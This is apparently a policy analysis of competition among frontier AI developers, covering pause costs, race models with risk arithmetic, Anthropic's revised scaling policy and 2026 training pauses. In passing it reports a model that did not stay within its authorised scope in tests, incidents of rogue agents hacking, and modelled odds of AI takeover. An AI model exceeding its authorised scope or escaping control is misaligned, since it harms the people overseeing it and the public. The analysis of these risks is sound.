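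The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers rely partly on American algorithms and on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so a halt would leave them less to copy. On this estimate, the upper end of Amodei's "year or two" is longer than the United States could pause alone before China caught up.

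The Project believes that American labs can't yet protect their models from theft by a state. If it is right, racing ahead might give China the same capabilities almost immediately, and slowing down to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead. The labs would have to improve their security faster than China closed the gap, and nobody knows whether they can.

Lifland proposes pausing first and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while also trying to slow China down. Amodei worries more than Lifland does about falling behind, and less about what the leader would build.

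### What waiting costs

AI might cure diseases, so people it could have saved would die during a delay. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes this seriously. A paper that Haggstrom discusses in *Full speed ahead* reverses a well-known warning about superintelligence to "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because people age and fall ill anyway. The paper compares how building superintelligence now or later would affect the life expectancy of people alive today, under various assumptions about how quickly alignment research reduces the danger.

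As a simplified example, suppose a person has a 1% chance of dying in the next year and safe superintelligence would prevent such deaths. Waiting a year for it lowers this person's chance of survival by about one percentage point, so the delay is worthwhile for them if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than that. Someone old or seriously ill would need a much larger reduction. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a smaller one, because a catastrophe would deprive those generations of everything.

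A slowdown at the frontier need not delay most of AI's benefits. Fist and Khan argue that limiting automated AI research could free talent and chips to bring existing AI into other fields. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, goes further in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He predicts that even AI frozen at its present abilities would transform the world over 20 years as much as the internet did. The argument is more convincing for office work and software than for diseases that today's models can't help cure.

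### A month of delay in invented numbers

A month of delay reduces risk because developers can find and fix faults before they build a more dangerous model. It also adds risk, because a careless rival may build that model first, or someone may do great harm with existing models in the meantime. The table uses invented numbers for both effects, in percentage points of catastrophe risk. In this example, the first month removes 2 points if it is used well, and the monthly benefit halves every six months as researchers run out of easy problems.

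| Month of delay | Learning removes | Exposure adds | Net effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month, used well | 2.0 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Seventh month, used well | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Thirteenth month, used well | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| First month, wasted | 0.0 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Seventh month, used well, with a careless rival close behind | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

With these numbers and no rival close behind, delay helps for the first eight months and does harm after that. If the developer wastes the time, delay does harm from the start.

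In the example's terms, Amodei's claim about 2023 is that a month of delay would have removed very little risk through learning. But exposure was presumably lower then too, since the models of the time could do less damage and no rival was close to anything catastrophic. The small benefit from learning therefore does not by itself show that a pause would have done harm.

### An estimate of what a slowdown could achieve

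The AI Futures Project puts numbers on a larger version of this trade-off. It imagines that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming the best human experts at almost every intellectual task. It supposes a 75% chance that AI would irreversibly take over during such a rush. Under the regime it favours, outside assessors would examine each company's safety case, a documented argument that its work is safe enough, and the government would cap the risk each company could take. The Project supposes that this would lower the chance of a takeover to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

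With three frontier companies, the Project converts the 40% to an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month. The arithmetic works if each company runs an equal and independent risk every month. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and a 0.95% chance of disaster in each leaves about a 60% chance of avoiding disaster altogether. The full-speed figure of 75% corresponds to about 2.5% per company per month. Even the lower rate would be extremely high in any other industry. The Project points out that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours.

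The 75% and 40% figures are judgements, and no experiment has measured them. The Project gives them "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. Someone who started from a 5% risk would see much less reason to slow down.

The calculation also shows a problem with a monthly limit. If the regime stretched the same progress from 18 months to 30, there would be 90 company-months, and a 1% risk in each would produce a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the government would have to lower the limit to just under 0.6%. A slower pace therefore reduces the total risk only if the risk per month falls faster than the number of months grows, which is the exposure problem on a larger scale.

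Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the Project's plan for an international slowdown, Plan A, goes ahead. Plan A puts the chance of anything like it happening at only 5–20%. It still favors an international agreement, because that could gain years and perhaps decades, whereas an American slowdown without China could gain about one year. If Lifland is right that very low risk requires many years, American rules alone can't achieve it.

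## Why competing developers go faster than they would choose together

The two-by-two games in the first section gave each developer a choice between restraint and racing. Real developers choose how fast to go and how much care to take, and researchers have built models in which competitors make these choices. In most of these models, competitors go faster, or take more risk, than they would if they decided together. The reason differs between models, and what a government should do depends on the reason.

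### Teams that win by skimping on safety

The best-known early model, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), deals with care rather than speed. In it, several teams try to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

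A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose there are *n* teams, none of which knows how capable anyone is, itself included. One team considers cutting its safety, *s*, by a hundredth. This raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* times its enmity, *e*. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases a disaster is now a hundredth more likely. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

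*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

up to the maximum of 1. With µ at 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams choose 0.2. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a few more cases, again with µ at 1, and gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
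| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model of the race, disaster is more likely when there are more teams or more enmity between them. Surprisingly, it is least likely when the teams have no information about capabilities. If every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader takes precautions only in proportion to its lead, so it takes few when a rival is close behind. Teams without that information can't adjust their precautions in this way.

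But extra teams can make the race safer when capability counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

The model has one winner, and each developer decides only once, so nobody can see a rival cutting corners and respond. The model also doesn't include time, so we can't use it to work out how many months a rule would gain.

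### A model with a calendar

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) follows three labs from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls this the takeoff period and takes the starting figures from the AI Futures Project's example in the previous section, in which the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

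Each lab divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, half goes to capability research and 5% to safety. The danger at any moment, written λ, is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*)

where *F* is the level of capability, from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. The term *h* is the danger of having a model that capable in use, and it mounts up with every month that passes. The term *k* is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It mounts up with progress, which is why the formula multiplies it by speed. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which shrinks both dangers. A year of safety research at the 5% level adds 1.03 to *S* and so multiplies every later danger by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

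Adding up λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75% probability corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. Gan puts three quarters of this hazard in the second half of the climb in capability, which at full speed takes only about the last three months.

Slowing down has the same two opposite effects as in the previous section's table of invented numbers. Labs reach each level of capability knowing more about safety, but they also spend longer at each level. At full speed, one more month lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.108 through learning and raises it by about 0.026 through exposure. Gan gives the net reduction as 8.3%, which matches these figures allowing for rounding. If nobody learned anything from safety research, only the exposure effect would remain, and even a common rule would leave the labs at full speed.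 The case for a slower race, like the case for a pause, therefore depends on someone learning more about safety in the meantime.

### Why halving research buys only four months

It takes a fixed amount of research to get through the takeoff period, after allowing for the help that stronger models give. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research output grows with the square root of the compute behind it, so a lab that never changes its research share doubles its output every year. If *x* is the percentage of compute that goes to capability research and *T* is the length of the period in months,

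2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The last bracket is 2.828 − 1, or 1.828. If a lab halves its research share from 50% to 25%, the square root is √2, or 1.414, and the right-hand side is 1 + 2.59 = 3.59. Since 2 to the power of 1.84 is about 3.59, the period lasts 1.84 years, or 22.1 months. Halving its research share delays the lab by only about four months, because its stock of chips keeps growing and it does the later part of the work with more of them.

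Under the same formula, stretching the period to 69 months requires cutting the research share to about 0.06%, less than an eight-hundredth of the full-speed level. A government that capped research at half or a quarter of its present level would gain far less time than the size of the cut suggests.

### The prize and the shared danger

The labs in Gan's model hurry for two reasons. The first is a commercial prize, which Gan sets at half of the whole industry's value at the end of the period. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together has a 55% chance of winning it, compared with one third if all three arrive at once. The second is that a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but each lab considers only its own ruin and ignores the harm to the other two. Gan calls this ignored harm the hazard externality.

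If one of three competing labs arrives a month later, it loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because later money is worth less, and about 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize get worse, or 2.75% in all. The delay protects all three labs, but the lab counts only the protection of its own stake, which is a third of the total. It will therefore wait only if the total benefit of the month reaches three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. At full speed, a month's delay is worth that much, so the labs stay at full speed.

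If one rule delays all three labs by the same month, no lab's odds of winning change, and each gets the full benefit of everyone's restraint. The only remaining loss is the 0.25%. The labs would therefore agree to delay together for one thirty-third of the benefit each would require to delay alone.

The table shows what happens when Gan removes the forces one at a time. The 37 months in the second row come from putting the research share into the arrival formula.

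| What drives the labs | Benefit they require before accepting one more month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces (the race) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize only | 2.75% | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| The hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

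How much of the race is due to the prize depends on whether we remove the prize or the externality first. Removing the prize first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the original risk and the risk under the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and then removing the prize closes only 39% of that original gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger needs three times the benefit to offset the same prize. Averaging the two results is a reasonable compromise, but only a convention.

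Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Gap between racing and the common rule | 69 points | 21 points |
| Prize's share of the gap, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Prize's share of the gap, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

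At the lower risk, then, more of the problem on average comes from labs not paying for the danger they impose on others. A government that believed the lower figure might put more effort into making them pay, for example through liability, and less into weakening commercial competition. The common rule is also less drastic at the lower risk. It leaves 0.72% of compute for capability research, which gives a takeoff period of about 48 months by the arrival formula.

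Even 48 months is probably far longer than one country could hold back its own companies without losing its lead. Gan also considers a common rule limited to a 12-month delay, about what the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain without China. The best rule within that limit cuts the risk from 75% to only 47%, and more than half of the benefit comes from delay beyond the first year.

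### What happens when only safety improves

The model can also test the rival view that governments can leave speed alone and require good safeguards. If every lab has to put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, safety knowledge grows about 1.6 times as fast. But because the labs are then in less danger, they raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which is all their remaining compute. The risk falls from 75.0% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under the same safety share and a common rule on speed.

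Labs also speed up when safety science improves. If each month of safety research produced a quarter more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept their pace, but it falls only to 66% because they speed up. Across the improvements that Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. This is a mild version of the earlier argument that safer models make racing more attractive. Most of the benefit of the safety work remains, so the result supports adding a limit on speed but gives no reason to neglect safeguards. Gan applies the result to the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety but doesn't limit how fast each lab goes, and concludes that the accord could lower the risk without slowing anyone.

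### One careful lab, more labs, or no secrets

If one of the three labs adopts the 0.06% research share alone, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%. The industry's risk falls to 57%, and that drop is about 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. If the lab limits itself to 10% instead, the drop is 30% of what a 10% limit on all three would achieve. Rivals don't always slow down in response, however. In Gan's baseline, they don't respond to a very slight slowdown by one lab, and with a smaller prize they would speed up.

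Adding labs makes each one race harder. With two labs, each puts 11% of its compute into capability research and the risk is 53%. With three, the share rises to 50%, and with four it reaches the 95% limit and the risk is 81%. These figures assume that an extra lab adds no risk if the pace of research stays the same. If each lab does add its own risk, the share each puts into research can fall as the number of labs grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculates.

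The oddest result is that, in the ideal case, openness would slow the labs to the pace the common rule would set, without anyone ordering them to. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so going faster would no longer help a lab win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each would bear the full danger of what it added.

Gan points out that real labs fall short of the ideal because they publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who read what they publish. The model also includes only catastrophic failures and loss of control, so it leaves out the harm people could do with published methods.

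### How far to trust the figures

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would settle on the example's assumed 50% research share. The model therefore can't show that real labs race this hard. If they do, the model implies that impatience and the externality together account for only 0.75 of the 8.3%, and the prize accounts for the rest.

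The fit fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger then falls in fewer months, so hurrying avoids more exposure, and no strength of contest makes a 50% share the labs' best choice. If the contest keeps its original strength and full speed takes 9 months, the labs go to the 95% limit and finish in 7. This is a problem because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the takeoff period, which Gan cites, range from 9 to 18 months. The fit also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%.

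Other simplifications could push the results either way. Each lab picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period, customer revenue during the period isn't counted, and the danger ends when the period does. The common rule is also the best one only for the labs themselves, without counting the patients who would wait longer for cures or everyone else a catastrophe would kill. The direction of the main result is more robust than its size. When Gan doubles the full-speed period to 36 months, the common rule still cuts research to almost nothing and lowers the risk to 4%.

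### Rivalry without a finish line

Unlike the previous two models, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has no prize to win. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, and each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, indefinitely. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions, rises at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

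Whether competing developers race depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of the safety threshold. In one of the paper's illustrations, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and the safety threshold advances at half of top speed. If both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, each gains a net 1 for every unit of capability they both add. They add it faster by half of top speed, so the gain from racing is 0.5. When the rate of disaster is below 0.5, the firms race, and lasting restraint is impossible. When it is above 1, a firm gains by easing off for a while even if its rival never will, so all-out racing is unstable. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping to the threshold are both stable.

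In the middle range of risk, the firms are again in an assurance game. At a disaster rate of 0.9, both would rather pace together. But a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once, so it needs to believe that the rival will slow too. At low risk, both firms earn more by racing together and would have no reason to sign a pact. If outsiders still faced an unacceptable danger, only a law would protect them. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, however, and note that firms that cared about wider losses would find pacing easier.

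Faster safety research favours pacing in this model, whereas it made Gan's labs speed up. Here, firms that keep to a safety threshold can move faster when the threshold advances faster, so they lose less by holding back. Safety research therefore seems more likely to reduce racing if a rule ties the permitted pace to it.

The two models that deal with information give different results because they assume different kinds of competition. In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about rivals usually raises the danger. Teams choose once and can't respond to one another, so they can use the knowledge only to decide when to skimp on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms interact repeatedly and can threaten to resume racing, but the threat works only if they can see what their rivals are doing. Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that hides its internal models can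 build up a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing may survive only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. AI developers are closer to the second case, which favours arrangements that make their work more visible, such as embedded evaluators.

A model's predictions also depend on how it treats the danger. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner takes everything, and the risk of catastrophe affects every player's payoff in the same way. The risk therefore cancels out of the decision about when to deploy and deters nobody, however severe the catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have a steady income to lose, so fear of catastrophe can restrain them.

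### More competitors and bigger budgets

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing for the reward of being first to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though achieving AGI would, on average, leave them worse off.

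Dziuda explains why firms race despite the risk of catastrophe in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether it competed or not, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may sincerely want common rules, which would relieve the pressure on all of them. Developers who ask for limits while spending billions on faster progress are therefore not necessarily hypocrites, though this argument doesn't show which of them are sincere.

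The model gives more reason than Gan's to expect a single firm's restraint to help, since rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. But a cap on compute could backfire in a market with few firms, where extra resources can make development safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Existing developers would presumably like this remedy, and Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents.

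### Whether there is anything to win

Some critics deny that there is a race at all. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) write mainly about the United States and China, but much of their case also applies to companies. They argue that AI has no clear endpoint like the Moon landing in the space race. Knowledge also spreads, so a leader's advances often help its rivals. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said little about its methods. The Chinese developer DeepSeek still released a reasoning model four months later, because o1 had shown competitors that the approach worked. Customers can also switch between models based on cost and convenience, which makes it hard to turn an early lead into lasting dominance.

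To support the point about leaks, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This is one example, and other leads may not shrink as quickly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concedes that those who favour racing see a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that they may overestimate the upside and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

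If the critics are right, the 2013 model no longer explains why developers would skimp on safety, because its teams do so only to finish first. Gan's results would be weaker but would still hold. When an early arrival is half as decisive, the labs put 8% of their compute into capability research, take 29 months and face a 49% risk. When it doesn't matter at all, they still go somewhat faster than a common rule would allow, and face a 12% risk instead of 6%, because the hazard externality remains. Fudenberg and Koh's results require only that profits depend on who is ahead, and pacing becomes easier if customers care less about capability.

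Developers are also driven by the prize they expect, whether or not it exists. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can create one. The strongest case they see for a real prize is recursive self-improvement, which could let a leader compound its advantage. They doubt that this would last, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. But they wrote in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei says began around that summer. If he is right, a lead of a few months could become nearly decisive. Epoch AI's index, however, showed no recent speed-up as of August, and if it is the better guide, their doubts still stand.

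In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that such a race would cause catastrophic harm within five years without new precautions.

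The panel was more optimistic about outcomes with "pragmatic mitigations" in place. Five risks, including dangerous capabilities, still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but competitive dynamics no longer did. This offers some support for acting on the race, since the panel apparently thought it easier to reduce than the capabilities themselves. The categories overlap, though, because a race can make dangerous capabilities arrive early. The panel's definition of catastrophe also included any loss of more than $100 billion, a far lower bar than the loss of control in Gan's model, so we can't use the survey to decide whether 75% or 25% is the better starting figure.

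## When one company slows down alone

A developer that slows down alone gives up part of its lead and protects rivals that do nothing in return. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone in 2026. In February of that year, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, for example in the biology needed for weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready. Anthropic wrote at the time that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) calls the 2023 policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

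Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise always allowed exceptions. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if any competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people thought the promise was binding anyway, and Anthropic did not correct them.

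Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. The policy cites a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet. Futurism quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

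The new policy still contains two promises to delay, but both depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic provisionally defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

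The second promise is how a player should behave in an assurance game, where each side does best by doing what the other does. But neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, where a pause would be hardest to keep and the danger is arguably greatest.

Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available by the time it finished. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND says that meeting its security standard for protecting models against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

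Williams and Freund point out that the old promise also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise they doubted Anthropic would have kept. They still think something was lost, because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger that might have pushed governments to act. A published report that finds the risk too high but justifies going ahead anyway would have less effect.

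The defence of Anthropic supports the case for governing the AI race as a whole. If it is correct, a company that had publicly promised to pause could not reasonably keep that promise unless its rivals faced similar limits.

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also halted research-cluster work that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, then let tasks resume one by one. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

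When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Its expanded monitoring will continue after the pause, and OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Its November statement doesn't quantify that cost or give the length of the pause. In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Development of the series evidently continued, since by the end of November Diario TI reported that OpenAI had rated a later version, GPT-6.2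 Astra, as high in its capacity for self-improvement.

Shelving a release is different from pausing training. A developer that shelves a model protects the public from it and loses sales, but may still be able to use the model for its own research. If the main danger is AI that speeds up AI development, only limits on training or internal use address that danger directly.

### What Anthropic stopped

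Anthropic also delayed a release before it delayed any training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on a software blog, cites Amodei's claim that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic later paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July.

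The autumn delay was different because no incident prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it could better detect misuse.

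Meanwhile, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Diario TI reports that more than 100 others will follow, including leaders of Anthropic's capability research. The company says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and built tightly restricted computing clusters to make its models' weights harder to steal. It kept selling its existing products and continued smaller-scale research. Amodei admitted that this would recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it, according to Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

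Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and presents his company's version as an experiment rather than a permanent commitment.

A company that waits 14 days before using a new model in its research loses less than 14 days of progress, because its researchers can still use the previous model. Suppose the new model would make them 20% faster. In 14 days with the old one, they do what would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose about 2.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose seven days. The wait gives people two weeks to study the new model before researchers use it to build its successor.

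### How much of a lead six weeks uses up

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The table shows how much of each lead six weeks (42 days) would use up. It takes "a few months" as three and also includes the AI Futures Project's estimates of the American lead over China.

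| Lead | Share used up by six weeks |
|---|---|
| 3 months over another American lab | 46% |
| 4 months over China (the Project's lower figure) | 35% |
| 6 months over China (Amodei's lower figure) | 23% |
| 8 months over China (the Project's upper figure) | 17% |
| 12 months over China (Amodei's upper figure) | 12% |

These shares are upper limits for a six-week delay, since Anthropic expects to make up some of the time. A company may fear its domestic rivals more than China because six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over those rivals but only a modest part of a year's lead over China.

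A company that delays may also give up more time than the world gains. Suppose Anthropic would reach some dangerous capability in ten months and its nearest rival in eleven. If Anthropic waits six weeks, the capability arrives after eleven months instead of ten, so the world gains one month and Anthropic loses first place. If Anthropic was behind, its delay gains the world no time. Anthropic's model might still be safer and harder to steal, which Amodei says is the purpose of the delay.

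In Gan's model, restraint by one lab is more effective than this. It achieves about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if all three labs followed it, partly because the lab's rivals slow down too.

### Whether outsiders could check

Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when the safety work is good enough.

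The best outside evidence for the delay is Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, in which the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. The 14-day wait is harder to check, because the company decides what counts as capability research and what counts as exempt safety work.

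Embedded evaluators could help. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zvi credits the labs for letting evaluators in but writes that they don't give evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect intellectual property.

If OpenAI paused, its rivals couldn't verify that it had stopped, just as OpenAI can't verify what standards they keep. This matters most in an assurance game, where a pause encourages others to slow down only if they believe it is happening.

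### What the rivals did meanwhile

According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google, said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, as 9to5Mac reported, less than a week before OpenAI announced its first pause. The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's pause with a rival speeding up. Meta's record was more mixed by September, when ETV Bharat reported Mark Zuckerberg's statement that it had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He nevertheless implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

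There is little sign that any company slowed because another had. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused after incidents involving their own models, and Zuckerberg cited concerns about Meta's models. Semafor reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both believed one company can't slow down without help from regulators. Google's behaviour fits that view.

Release dates are weak evidence, though. Developers train models well before they release them, so Google had probably done much of the work on its autumn models before OpenAI's September pause. A rival could also be slowing its training now without outsiders noticing. By early December it was too soon to see any response to the delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November, although investors, and presumably rivals, could have read about it in October.

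### Whether good practice spreads

Amodei's "race to the top" is the main argument that one company's restraint can change how others behave. He says recruits, customers and the media sometimes push other companies to adopt Anthropic's practices. Other companies can also directly adopt any safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best evidence that one company's safety measures can spread to others. Within months of its publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic, and they note that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Some developers also introduced filters against biological weapons similar to Anthropic's. More recently, OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

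This doesn't prove that Anthropic caused all of it, since the other companies faced many of the same risks and critics. The evidence on hiring is even weaker, because it comes mostly from Amodei's own account. Zvi suspects that some applicants praise Anthropic's practices because they want to fit in there, which could lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care. He concedes that the effects are usually good.

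A company can also set a bad example by weakening its promises. Williams and Freund worry that companies that copied Anthropic's promises will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding the safety reports and published goals that Anthropic introduced in exchange.

Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise is in some tension with the race to the top. If its example can raise standards across the industry, other companies might be expected to copy its pauses too. Pauses probably spread less easily because a company can copy a safety framework or a filter without losing much ground, whereas a pause gives an advantage to every rival that doesn't copy it. Recruits can also read a published framework but can't see whether a training run has stopped. The race to the top therefore seems to work better for practices that outsiders can see and companies can adopt without falling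 behind than it does for pacing.

### Whether the example requires staying in front

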